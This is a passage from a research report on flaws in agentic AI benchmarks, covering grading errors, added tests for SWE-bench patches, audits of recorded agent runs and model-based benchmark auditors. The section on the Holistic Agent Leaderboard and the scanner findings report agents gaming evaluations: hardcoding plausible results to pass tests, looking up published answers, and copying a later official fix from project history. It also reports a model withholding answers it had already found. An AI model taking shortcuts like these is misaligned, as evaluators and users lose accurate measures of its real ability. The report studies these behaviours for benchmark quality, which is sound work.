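### Ten benchmarks and one checklist

Zhu and colleagues made a checklist from such problems and applied it to ten popular open-source benchmarks. They found that seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Only Cybench, a set of security exercises, met every applicable requirement for both kinds of validity.

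A benchmark counts as flawed if it misses a single requirement, so these counts do not mean that seven benchmarks have badly wrong scores. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning work, counts as flawed in task validity because its prompt does not state the versions of important tools. SWE-bench Verified counts as flawed in outcome validity because its makers did not measure the quality of its tests with an objective metric, such as how much of the code the tests run. Neither finding measures how many results are wrong.

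The classification also involves some judgement. In the checklist, Zhu and colleagues record τ-bench's free passes under outcome validity and report no flaw in its task validity, but elsewhere in the paper they use the same free passes as an example of poor task validity. Moving them to task validity would raise the first count from seven to eight.

Nine of the ten benchmarks did not report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. The exception was GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, which was tested with a plain search engine. This gap is easy to fix. A single run of a do-nothing agent on τ-bench would have revealed its 38% score before anyone used the benchmark to compare models.

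### Correcting a score for known errors

If developers cannot remove all errors, Zhu and colleagues want them to report how the errors affect results. Their example is BIRD, in which agents translate questions into database queries. They cite a check that found errors in 11.65% of the reference queries, and propose the correction

corrected score = e + (1 − 2e) × reported score,

where e is the error rate. The formula assumes that a recorded pass is wrong with probability e and that a recorded fail is wrong equally often. The leading system's 74.9% becomes about 69%. Allowing for random variation as well, they conclude that its true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th.

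The uncertainty about ranks is a useful warning, but the correction is doubtful. An incorrect reference query is more likely to fail a correct answer than to pass a wrong one, since a wrong answer passes only if it produces the same wrong result as the reference. If every agent failed all the tasks with incorrect references, the leader's score on the remaining tasks would be 74.9 / 88.35, or about 85%, but the formula lowers the leader's score. It also raises the weakest system listed from 6.3% to about 16.5%, which would mean most of its successes had been marked as failures.

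### Adding tests to expose wrong patches

Programming benchmarks allow a more direct check. Researchers can take patches that agents submitted, write new tests and see which patches still pass. The difficulty is knowing what result a new test should expect. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, use the human fix as the standard. Let P be the program with the human fix, P′ the program with the agent's patch and T a set of tests. If both versions solve the issue, they should give the same results:

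P(T) = P′(T).

Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o find suitable places in a project for new tests and write them, at an average cost of $1.60 per task. Whenever the two versions gave different results, two of the researchers examined the tests and patches by hand, which guards against overly strict new tests.

One task is to make `PolyFit`, a curve-fitting function in the Python charting library seaborn, handle missing x or y values. The original test removes x and y from the same rows. A patch from an IBM agent deletes missing values from the two lists separately and raises an error if the lists end up with different lengths. It passes the original test because both lists lose the same number of values, but it fails the new test, which removes only x values. If the lists were missing the same number of values in different rows, the patch could apparently pair x values with the wrong y values without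 raising an error.

Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (5.2%) and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite (7.7%). The 26 Verified tasks had all passed the 2024 screening, whose rating scale did not cover this fault. On those tasks, 584 patches had passed the original tests, but the new tests showed that 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. On the 23 Lite tasks, the figure was 170 of 599 (28.4%). Most patches that passed the inadequate tests therefore also passed the new ones.

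The researchers also found a fault in how SWE-bench reads test results. After running the tests, its software searches the log for the names of those that passed. Some entries for Django tests run over two lines, and the software recorded a description such as "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Errors like this affected the test lists of 54.2% of the tasks in Verified. Most had no visible effect, but correcting them revealed another 79 patches in Verified that should have failed, nearly as many as the new tests had revealed.

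With both corrections, 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard changed rank (24.4%), as did 18 of the 44 on Lite (40.9%). The scores changed much less. On Verified, Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the agent devlo from 54.2% to 53.6%, so the two tied for first place. No agent on Lite lost more than 2.7 points. So many ranks changed mostly because the agents' original scores were close.

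The 5.2% and 7.7% are minimums. The method could only examine tasks for which an agent had produced a patch that passed the original tests, and it finds an error only if GPT-4o generates a test case that exposes it. Yu and colleagues released their tests and corrected software, so other researchers can apply them to new agents.

### Tests written for a particular patch

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found a larger effect with a more targeted method. They studied 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, produced by three agents. They first ran all of each project's existing tests, because the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, a flaw that can be fixed without writing new tests. This exposed 68 patches (7.8%) that broke something else, and lowered the three agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2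 points.

Next, they had a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, compare each patch with the human fix and write a test that would give different results on the two. They ran each test 20 times on both versions to exclude tests with unstable results. They found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the human fix.

Such a test exposed a faulty patch for the SymPy task sympy-22714. SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers. One agent instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. The original tests covered only ordinary points. The new test uses a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the agent's patch fails to reject.

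A patch that behaves differently from the human fix may still be correct, because the issue may allow both behaviours. Wang, Pradel and Liu therefore examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly incorrect (28.6%) and 4 correct (5.2%), and could not decide about the other 51 (66.2%). From the cases they were certain about, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are incorrect, and that counting these as correct raises the agents' scores by a little over 6 points.

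This is far more than in Yu and colleagues' study, where the 169 misgraded patches on Verified come to about 0.75 points per agent. Much of the difference comes from the methods, because Yu and colleagues added tests to a task and ran them on every patch for that task, while Wang, Pradel and Liu wrote new tests for each patch and also ran the project's other tests. The three agents that Wang, Pradel and Liu studied also solved more tasks than most on the December 2024 leaderboard that Yu and colleagues used, so they had more passes that could be wrong.

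The estimate has a wide range because 51 patches remain undecided. If the sample is typical, about a fifth of all passing patches differ from the human fix in a way that two researchers could not classify as right or wrong, even with the issue, the code and the human fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu also criticise the benchmark's underspecified issue statements, which probably account for many of these cases. If an issue does not say how a program should treat an unusual input, a new test for that input may fail a patch for a real mistake or for a choice the agent was free to make. Someone must decide what the task requires before better tests can settle such a case.

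## Re-reading the recorded runs of agents

Researchers can test a programming agent's patch again months later, because the patch contains everything the agent submitted. An agent that works through websites or desktop programs may submit only a one-line answer, and the website it used may have changed since. To find out what happened, a reviewer needs the recorded run, a log of every action with the agent's written reasoning and, ideally, a screenshot of each step.

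A task's files can show that its grader demands an exact phrase, but only the recorded runs can show whether an agent failed because it worded the right answer differently, or whether an error page stopped it before it could answer.

### 150 failed runs by computer-use agents

Computer-use agents operate websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-read 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The benchmarks were OSWorld and WebArena, both discussed earlier in this report; VisualWebArena, which has web tasks that depend on images; WorkArena, which has office tasks in the business software ServiceNow; and AssistantBench, which has questions that require searching the open web.

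Each run received one of four labels: genuine failure, false negative, broken task, or unclear if there was not enough evidence to decide. In this study, a task is broken if its instruction is impossible to carry out, its reference answer is outdated, or its environment blocks the agent.

Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately labelled all 150 runs using the same written rules. They gave the same verdict on about 139 runs, but for about 63 of those they disagreed about why the agent had failed. Two groups of people then reviewed all 74 disputed runs and 30 undisputed ones, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. If the two groups agreed, their label was final. Otherwise, a majority vote decided. The remaining 46 runs kept the label the two models had agreed on.

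| Benchmark | Runs | Genuine failures | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The verdict was wrong in 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). False negatives made up 10.7% of the runs and broken tasks 4.7%.

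The rates for single benchmarks are much less certain. By the same method, the interval is 0% to about 14% for WorkArena and about 10% to 42% for WebArena. WorkArena's good result is still plausible, because its grader checks particular records and fields in a business database, so a correct result is less likely to take an unexpected form.

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. All five errors on WebArena were correct answers that the grader's string matching rejected. In one task, the agent had to list which of the top ten posts in a book forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five posts, but the grader rejected its answer.

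On AssistantBench, all five errors came from broken tasks. In one, which asked about places to eat, DuckDuckGo returned an error, and when the agent tried Google, it met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs out. The same agent might have met neither obstacle on another day, so the result depends partly on when somebody ran it, though one could argue that a resourceful agent would have found a third way to search.

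An OSWorld task about the battery's charge level leaves no such doubt. The agent works on a virtual machine, which has no battery, and `/sys/class/power_supply`, the system folder that would describe one, was empty.

The recordings also confirm that most of the failures were fair. The most common cause of genuine failure was repeating an action that had no effect, which accounted for 36 of the 122 cases. One WorkArena agent, for example, clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

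*SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions by searching the web, had to remove similar errors before analysing the agents' mistakes. A model acting as judge had marked 1,674 runs as incorrect. Annotators discarded 26% of them, leaving 1,243, because the answer was acceptable after all, the question was flawed, the search tool had returned nothing, or the recording was incomplete. The share of wrong verdicts is lower than 26%, because an incomplete recording is not evidence that the verdict was wrong.

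### How much depends on the reviewer

On the 104 runs that all reviewers labelled, Claude found wrong verdicts in 7.7%, GPT-5.5 and one group of people in 13.5%, and the other group in 20.2%. The interval of 10.4% to 22.0% accounts for random variation in which runs were sampled, but not for these differences between reviewers.

Dong and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The two models' verdicts had a κ of 0.71 over all 150 runs. On the 104 shared runs, κ was 0.59 between the two groups of people, but only 0.19 to 0.32 between a group and a model. These runs include every case that divided the models, so agreement on a random sample would probably be higher. Even so, the models seem to share some habits of judgement that people don't, and 46 of the final labels depend on the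 models alone. Over the 150 runs, GPT-5.5 found 14 false negatives and Claude found 10, compared with 16 in the final labels. If the models also missed a few among those 46 runs, the published rate is slightly too low.

A reviewer who knows that an agent failed may look harder for a fault in the task. This bias doesn't seem to explain all the faults that models detect from recorded runs, since Wang and colleagues report that their auditing tool also flagged many tasks that the agent had passed.

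A reviewer's verdicts also depend on what the recording includes. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude changed 13. The number of false negatives detected fell from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude. Without screenshots, a reviewer often has only the agent's own account of what it did, which is weak evidence that the grader was wrong.

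### From wrong verdicts to points

The 15.3% is a share of fails, so its effect on a score depends on how many fails there are. If S is the score and f the share of fails that are false negatives, correcting them gives

corrected score = S + f(1 − S).

With S = 50% and f = 10.7%, the score rises by about 5 points, to 55.3%. Dropping the broken tasks from the benchmark as well would bring it to 56.7%.

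At a score of 80%, the same f would add only 2 points. But f will probably rise as agents improve, because genuine failures become rarer while the faulty graders remain. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and its grader rejects correct work on 5 of them. At most 5 of the 50 failures are false negatives for an agent that scores 50, but they could be 5 of the 10 failures for an agent that scores 90. An f measured on one set of agents may therefore be far too low for stronger ones.

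The formula also leaves out undeserved passes. Dong and colleagues sampled only fails, and they acknowledge that their audit can't say how many passes were wrong. If h is the share of passes that the agent did not earn, the full correction is

corrected score = S + f(1 − S) − hS.

At a score of 50%, an h of 10.7% would cancel the gain. On WebArena, correcting the false negatives would add about 11 points to a score of 50%, while Zhu and colleagues estimated that undeserved passes raise scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. False negatives may be the larger problem there, although the 11 points come from only five runs and the two studies looked at different agents.

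### Checking passes as well as fails

In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked both kinds of result with a model-based tool of the same name, which breaks an instruction into separate requirements and looks for evidence of each one. They applied it to 814 recorded runs from OSWorld, WebArena and the phone-task benchmark AndroidWorld, and its verdict contradicted the official result in 81 of them. A second model then judged those 81 runs without being shown the official result or VeriCUA's verdict. Its judgment matched VeriCUA's on 51 runs and the benchmark's on 20, and was undecided on 10.

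This suggests that about 6% of the 814 results were wrong. If half of all runs fail and 15.3% of those fails are wrong, wrong fails alone make up nearly 8% of runs. The error rates in the two studies are therefore roughly similar, but no person checked the 51 cases, and VeriCUA misses errors when it makes the same mistake as the grader or gives no verdict.

The 51 cases could include errors in either direction. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues let VeriCUA directly inspect the OSWorld machines after each run. VeriCUA accepted 28 runs that the official grader had marked as failures, and the grader was probably wrong in about 18 of them.

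Undeserved passes are harder to notice in a recording because the ending usually looks right. In one phone task from a different dataset, two of three model judges accepted the agent's park recommendation, even though a map 18 steps earlier had shown a closer park. Some errors leave no trace in a recording, for example when a document looks correct on screen but the agent never saved it.

### Log analysis on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

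People can read 150 runs, but a large evaluation produces thousands. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They analysed 1,634 of the runs with Docent, a tool in which language models search logs for behaviour that the user describes. These runs came from AssistantBench, SciCode (programming scientific algorithms) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of published papers from their code and data). They checked a sample of Docent's findings by hand.

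In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These failures were not necessarily unfair, because an agent can get past an obstacle and then fail for another reason, and on CORE-Bench, installing missing software is part of the test. Dong and colleagues counted a task as broken only if it could not be completed, and arrived at 4.7%.

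On AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed tasks, so unclear prompts do not explain every failure over the format of an answer.

Sometimes the agent could not obey every instruction. AssistantBench includes an instruction to return a blank answer if the agent can't find the information. The agent program that Kapoor and colleagues used included an instruction to return an answer anyway and set a separate field to "false". Some models responded by explaining why they had found nothing, which the grader counted as a wrong answer. Each instruction is reasonable alone, and the second is not in the benchmark, so a reviewer who read only the benchmark's files would have missed the conflict.

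AssistantBench also tells agents not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, followed this instruction so strictly that they withheld answers they had already found.

In the logs, Kapoor and colleagues also found agents taking shortcuts. In eight AssistantBench runs, agents found the official answer online, either in a published copy of the dataset or in a paper. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. The most serious problem was in the official code of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, which includes an agent whose prompt contains worked examples, some of them taken from the benchmark's own tasks. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after paying for the runs, and they excluded that agent's results.

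### Scanners for four kinds of flaw

If models are to search recorded runs for flaws, somebody has to measure how many they miss. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, did this for four kinds, which they adapted from Zhu and colleagues' checklist:

- The agent can see the answer without doing the work.
- The agent can guess the answer.
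- The prompt leaves the format of the answer ambiguous, which includes other unstated requirements.
- A tool or part of the environment fails.

For each kind of flaw, the researchers wrote a scanner, which is instructions for a model to read a run and rate the flaw from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects whether agents pass). A rating of 2 or 3 counted as a flag. They developed the scanners on one set of runs, then tested them on other runs from SWE-bench Verified, CORE-Bench, KernelBench, CVE-Bench and a newer version of τ-bench. People graded a selection of flagged and unflagged runs, and the researchers adjusted the results to represent the whole set.

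A scanner's sensitivity is the share of real flaws that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

A scanner can't get a high F1 by flagging everything, which lowers its precision, or by flagging only the most obvious case, which lowers its sensitivity.

| Flaw | Model | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
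|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable answer | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Visible answer | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Ambiguous format | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

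The scanners' F1 scores range from 0.14 to 0.74. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because most runs have no tool failure, and a scanner can be right about those runs by flagging nothing. Even the worst scanner agreed with people on 87% of runs.

Claude and GPT-5.4 both did poorly at detecting ambiguous formats, the flaw most relevant to underspecified prompts. Claude found less than half of these flaws, and GPT-5.4 found a quarter. Counting a flag from either model raises the share found to 61%, but 70% of the flags are then false alarms.

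GPT-5.4 raised some false alarms because it lacked context about a benchmark's purpose. On CORE-Bench, it often reported missing software as a tool failure. In one simulated τ-bench conversation, the customer asked which order contained a tablet, the customer-service agent told them, and GPT-5.4 reported this as a leaked answer.

The human grades are also an imperfect standard. The graders could see the scanners' output for the test runs, which may have made the scanners look better than they are. The people in Dong and colleagues' audit, by contrast, worked blind. Mohl and colleagues also say that graders often had reasonable disagreements about what counted as a flaw.

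### How many runs are enough

Mohl and colleagues also worked out how many runs a reviewer must read before concluding that a flaw is rare. Suppose that a share p of runs show the flaw and the reviewer notices it with probability s. The chance of finding nothing in n runs is

(1 − p × s)ⁿ.

To rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a reviewer has to read enough runs that the chance of finding no flaws would be at most 5% if the true rate were 5%. A person who notices 80% of flaws would need to find none in about 75 runs, and a scanner that detects half would need about 120. GPT-5.4 detected only 25% of ambiguous formats, so it would need about 240. Measuring a flaw's rate to within about 5 percentage points takes around 200 runs if the rate is below 10%.

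These figures assume that people check every flag and that the runs are independent, which several runs of the same task are not.

A flaw can also exist without showing up in any run. While developing the scanners, Mohl and colleagues deliberately gave agents access to the solutions. The agents often ignored them and did the work honestly, sometimes failing with their own solution. Clean runs therefore show that the agents tested rarely exploited a flaw, which supports their scores, but a later agent could still exploit it.

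### What the scanners found

CORE-Bench had all four kinds of flaw. Many of its questions ask for a number without specifying how many significant digits, so a correct value can fail because of rounding. One question asks for the colour of a line in a chart. The expected answer is "blue", and the grader rejects "light blue" and the matching colour code.

Other CORE-Bench tasks are too easy to pass. One tells the agent to process images, train a model and draw a chart by running three programs in order, and then to report the labels of two lines in the chart. GPT-5.4 found the labels, "top_1 distances" and "top_2 distances", in the third program's plotting code and answered without running anything. In other tasks, models guessed successfully from the conventions of scientific papers, for example by reporting a p-value as "<0.05".

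On the SWE-bench Verified task django-16950, the scanners found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had searched the project's history, found the official fix that was made later, and copied it along with its comment. Some other issues describe the exact fix, so the agent has little to work out.

The prompt in one CVE-Bench run contains an ambiguity that is easy to overlook. The agent had to steal a file and send its contents in the form `{'file_path': 'file_content'}`. It first used the literal word `file_path` as the key and did not pass. It then reread the instruction, used the file's actual path, `/tmp/secret`, and passed. The human grade for this run was 1, a potential flaw. The agent could try again here, but it would have failed on a benchmark that allows only one submission.

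### How regrading changed a CORE-Bench score

In December 2025, the team behind CORE-Bench declared the benchmark solved, partly because it had corrected such grading errors. Kapoor (2025) reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% on the hardest version in the team's own agent program. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, ran the model in Anthropic's program Claude Code, where it scored 78%. He also noticed that the grader was rejecting correct answers. After the team checked these by hand, the score rose to 95%.

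The scores correspond to 35 of 45 tasks before the regrading and 42 of 44 after it, so only 2 of the 10 original failures were genuine. The team accepted the model's answers on eight tasks and removed another whose dataset was no longer online. The model had presumably passed one of these nine already, since otherwise only one failure would remain.

One cause was the way the team had set the accepted range for numerical answers. They ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. For three runs, the usual formula gives roughly

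mean ± 5 × standard deviation.

This works if the results vary a little, but it made the grader strictest on the papers that were easiest to reproduce. If all three runs give exactly the same number, the standard deviation is zero and the range shrinks to that number, so a tiny rounding difference on another computer counts as an error.

Other tasks were underspecified, and the grader accepted only one of several valid interpretations. Opus 4.5 also often used a correct method that the team had not anticipated. Kapoor explains that nobody had noticed these problems because the best agents scored only about 20% when the team built the benchmark. Weak agents rarely get far enough to produce a correct answer that the grader rejects. Opus 4.5 is a stronger agent, and at least 70% of its recorded failures were false negatives, compared with 10.7% in Dong and colleagues' sample.

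The 95% may be somewhat too high, because the team describes rechecking only answers the grader had rejected. Mohl and colleagues found the visible answers in the easier versions of CORE-Bench. However, agents in the hardest version also receive the papers' code, so they could presumably read some chart labels in it too.

The regrading also made the model harder to compare with others. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a manually checked score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also in Claude Code, has an automatic score of 62.2%. The gap between the two models is 15.6 points when both are scored automatically, but 33.3 points when Opus 4.5's corrected score of 95.5% is compared with Sonnet 4.5's uncorrected score.

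## Audits of benchmarks by language models

The CORE-Bench team learned of its grading errors only when the grader rejected a strong agent's correct answers. Many flaws are visible in a task's files before any agent runs, but finding them by hand means comparing several long files line by line for each of hundreds of tasks. Several research groups have used language models for this work, which the models can do for less than a dollar per task.

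### How a model audits a task

BenchGuard, the tool built by Tu and colleagues, sends a model one request per task. The request contains the instruction, the reference solution and grading script with numbered lines, and a description of the data and the environment. It takes the model through six steps:

1. Work out what output the instruction asks for.
2. Trace the reference solution line by line and compare it with the instruction.
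3. Trace the grading script, and check that it measures what the instruction asks for and accepts every valid format.
4. Look for missing or contradictory information in the instruction.
5. Look for faults in the environment, such as wrong paths or missing software.
6. Merge duplicates and write up the findings.

In step 4, the model must separate details an agent could discover, such as the column names in a data file, from choices the agent could not, such as a statistical threshold. Only a missing choice counts as a flaw. In step 6, two findings count as one if one fix would remove both.

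Each finding cites the relevant file and lines, suggests a repair, and has a severity rating and a confidence between 0 and 1. Tu and colleagues warn that the confidence values are not calibrated, so findings with a confidence of 0.9 may not be correct 90% of the time. The cited lines are more useful because a reviewer can check whether the contradiction is there.

BenchGuard's rules assign a flaw to the instruction when it could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution. A high count of underspecified prompts is therefore partly a result of this rule.

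Auto Benchmark Audit, by Wang and colleagues, uses two agents. One downloads the benchmark and lists where each task's instruction, solution and tests are. The other opens those files with command-line tools, so it can follow a grading function from one file into another. The audit costs about $0.60 per task, compared with $0.12 for the most expensive model in BenchGuard. The auditor can work from the files alone or also read recorded runs, as the scanners in the previous section do.

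*AgentSuite* (Suh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool, COBA, which combines fixed rules with review by a model. It looks for mismatches between the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. The paper reports that COBA closely matches expert reviewers on widely used agent benchmarks. The investigator agents that OpenAI used on SWE-bench Pro are another example of this approach.

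### Twelve confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench

ScienceAgentBench's developers and nine subject experts reviewed its 102 tasks in several rounds. Tu and colleagues later reported 12 defects, all of which the developers confirmed. Seven were in the instructions, four in the reference solutions and one in a grading script. The defects include the wrong data file and the confusion between drug names and SMILES strings described earlier.

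Claude Opus 4.6 exactly identified 10 of the 12 listed defects in ScienceAgentBench, and each of the other four models identified 7. Together, the five models identified 11. The list came from the same auditing process, so it omits any defects that process overlooked, and the tool's detection rate across all defects could be lower than 11 in 12. If the benchmark had 30 defects, for example, the models would have found about a third of them and still scored 11 out of 12.

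Tu and colleagues say that the list is not an independent test of recall (also called sensitivity). But the confirmations show that these 12 flaws are real and that careful human review had missed them.

The models did better when they could also read programs that agents had written for the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 instead of 10, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each found 10 instead of 7, and the five models together found all 12. An agent's program can reveal a hidden assumption, for example by producing a correct result in an order that the grader does not accept.

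### A comparison with experts on BixBench

BixBench, a set of 205 bioinformatics tasks, allows a fairer test. Experts had re-reviewed 50 of its tasks without using BenchGuard and revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues, 21 of which were underspecified instructions. They then ran five models on the 50 tasks.

| Auditor | Exact matches (of 24) | At least partial matches | Findings | Cost |
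|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 23 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 14 | 43 | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 21 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 19 | 66 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 14 | 58 | $3.64 |
| All five together | 20 | 23 | 383 | $14.38 |

A partial match means that the model criticised the right part of the task but did not identify the exact problem.

The best single model matched 13 issues, while the five together matched 20, so the models must have missed different issues. Pooling them also leaves a reviewer with 383 findings, many of them duplicates. Keeping only issues that at least three models identified would reduce the 20 matches to 11, fewer than Claude Opus 4.6 found alone.

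Another model judged whether each finding matched an expert's issue, and the number of matches varied with the model used. There were 20 matches with Gemini 3.0 Flash, 19 with GPT-5.4, and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tu and colleagues checked every exact match among the 20 by hand and found no errors, which makes that count more credible.

The remaining 272 findings matched none of the experts' issues, even partly. Tu and colleagues sorted them in under an hour, putting 248 into categories such as general complaints about the grader, objections to defensible scientific choices, and requests for information that the agent already had. The other 24 pointed to strong possible contradictions in five tasks. In one task, the grader deletes the minus sign from a number before checking it. Another task asks about a jackdaw, but the expected answer seems to describe a zebra finch. The $14.38 therefore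 buys a list of suspected flaws that someone who knows the field must still check.

### Two missing samples

The fifth of these tasks is a differential expression analysis, which compares how active each gene is in two groups of samples. The instruction asks about all genes with a significant difference. Before the comparison, the reference program removes two samples, KL3 and WL3, which the instruction never mentions.

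Removing a sample can change which genes count as significant. Suppose one group has four samples, with activity levels of 10, 11, 10 and 30 for some gene. The average is 15.25 and the values vary widely. Without the last sample, the average falls to 10.3 and the values are nearly equal, so a small difference from the other group may become significant. An agent that keeps every sample could therefore end up with a different list of genes from an analysis that removes one.

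All five models reported the missing samples as a serious flaw, but the experts had left the task unchanged. Tu and colleagues think the experts probably did so because the program's author knew a methodological reason for removing the samples. Researchers often exclude samples that look unreliable, so a specialist might see nothing odd in those lines of code. An agent might also look for unreliable samples, but it could reasonably remove a different pair or none.

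Nobody has confirmed this defect, which Tu and colleagues call only a strong possible inconsistency. They suggest either mentioning the removal in the instruction or keeping the two samples. Running the reference program with all the samples would show whether the expected answer changes.

The experts had not marked this flaw, so the comparison counts all five findings as unmatched, as it would false alarms. The share of findings that match the experts' list therefore understates how often the models are right. The list also contains at least one doubtful entry. The experts added an instruction to give an answer as a decimal, not a percentage, although the model that grades the task accepts both.

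### One major issue in every four tasks

Wang and colleagues tested their auditor on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They chose benchmarks cited in at least two of five recent model announcements and added others from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. At $0.60 per task, the audit would have cost about $20,000.

Working from the files alone, Claude Opus 4.7 reported at least one major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. A major issue means that it is almost impossible to know what a passing answer requires, or that the tests check the wrong thing. A minor issue is a gap that a competent developer could fill with some effort, although some developers would choose a different reasonable interpretation and fail.

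Reviewers checked these verdicts by examining 56 major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. One finding they rejected concerns a task that asks for sources on 20 AI models and gives priority to official websites. The auditor objected that, for one model, the grader accepts only a link to a private user's copy of the code. The objection seems reasonable, so some of the disagreements may be matters of judgement.

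If 73% of flagged tasks are flawed, the share of flawed tasks falls from 25.7% to about 19%. If partial agreement counts too, it falls to 23%. These figures are probably too low for the tasks the auditor flagged, because the reviewers judged individual findings, not whole tasks. Flagged tasks average 1.6 major findings, and a task is flawed if any of them is correct. If a task has two findings, each with an independent 73% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.27² ≈ 93%.

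The 73% is based on only 56 findings, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 83%. None of the 12 benchmarks comes from the medical or safety domains, which supply 38% of the tasks with major issues, and the auditor could be much less reliable in those domains.

### Flaws that the auditor missed

False alarms make the rate too high, but missed flaws make it too low. Allowing for both gives

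true rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

The best evidence on recall comes from Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had proposed repairs without seeing the audit. Wang and colleagues identified 21 separate issues that these repairs addressed. Their auditor had found 14 of them exactly and 3 in part. If precision is 73% and recall is 14/21, the true rate would be about 28%, slightly above the reported rate.

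One of the 14 is in a task where the agent runs Windows 3.11 on a simulated computer and lets other programs send it key presses. The simulator, QEMU, offers several ways to do this, but the test only tries to connect at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`. The reference solution uses that location, but the prompt does not mention it. The issues that the auditor missed include files left in a container that made it possible to cheat.

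However, the auditor had recorded runs to read in this test, and the model was Claude Opus 4.6. The 25.7% comes from a newer model that had only the files. Across eight benchmarks, auditing with recorded runs raised the share of tasks with major issues by an average of 8.5 points. The auditor's recall from files alone may therefore be lower than 14 out of 21. Other reviews of the same agent benchmarks also suggest this:

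| Benchmark | Tasks | Major issue, from files alone | Minor issue only | Flawed tasks in another review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 5 (5.6%) | 19 (21.3%) | 28 (31%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 21 (4.2%) | 36 (7.2%) | at least 82 (16.4%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 85 (11.6%) | 142 (19.4%) | 200 to 249 (27% to 34%) |

The comparison for Terminal-Bench 2 comes from *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re), which combined automatic checks with a model acting as judge. The comparisons for the other two benchmarks come from OpenAI's reviews.

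On all three benchmarks, the auditor reported major issues in less than half as many tasks as the other reviewers considered flawed. Including minor issues brings its totals for Terminal-Bench 2 and SWE-bench Pro close to those of the other reviews, so part of the difference comes from how severe a flaw must be to count. For SWE-bench Verified, the auditor's total is still lower, at 57 tasks compared with at least 82. The auditor did flag both tasks that OpenAI had published as examples, pylint-4551 and sympy-18199. Wang and colleagues report that the auditor made no web searches, but the model could have read about these tasks in training.

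The 25.7% figure is an average over many kinds of task, including medical questions and image recognition, and the auditor's error rate probably differs between them. This makes the figure an unreliable estimate of the flaw rate of agent benchmarks.

### Do complicated tasks have more flaws?

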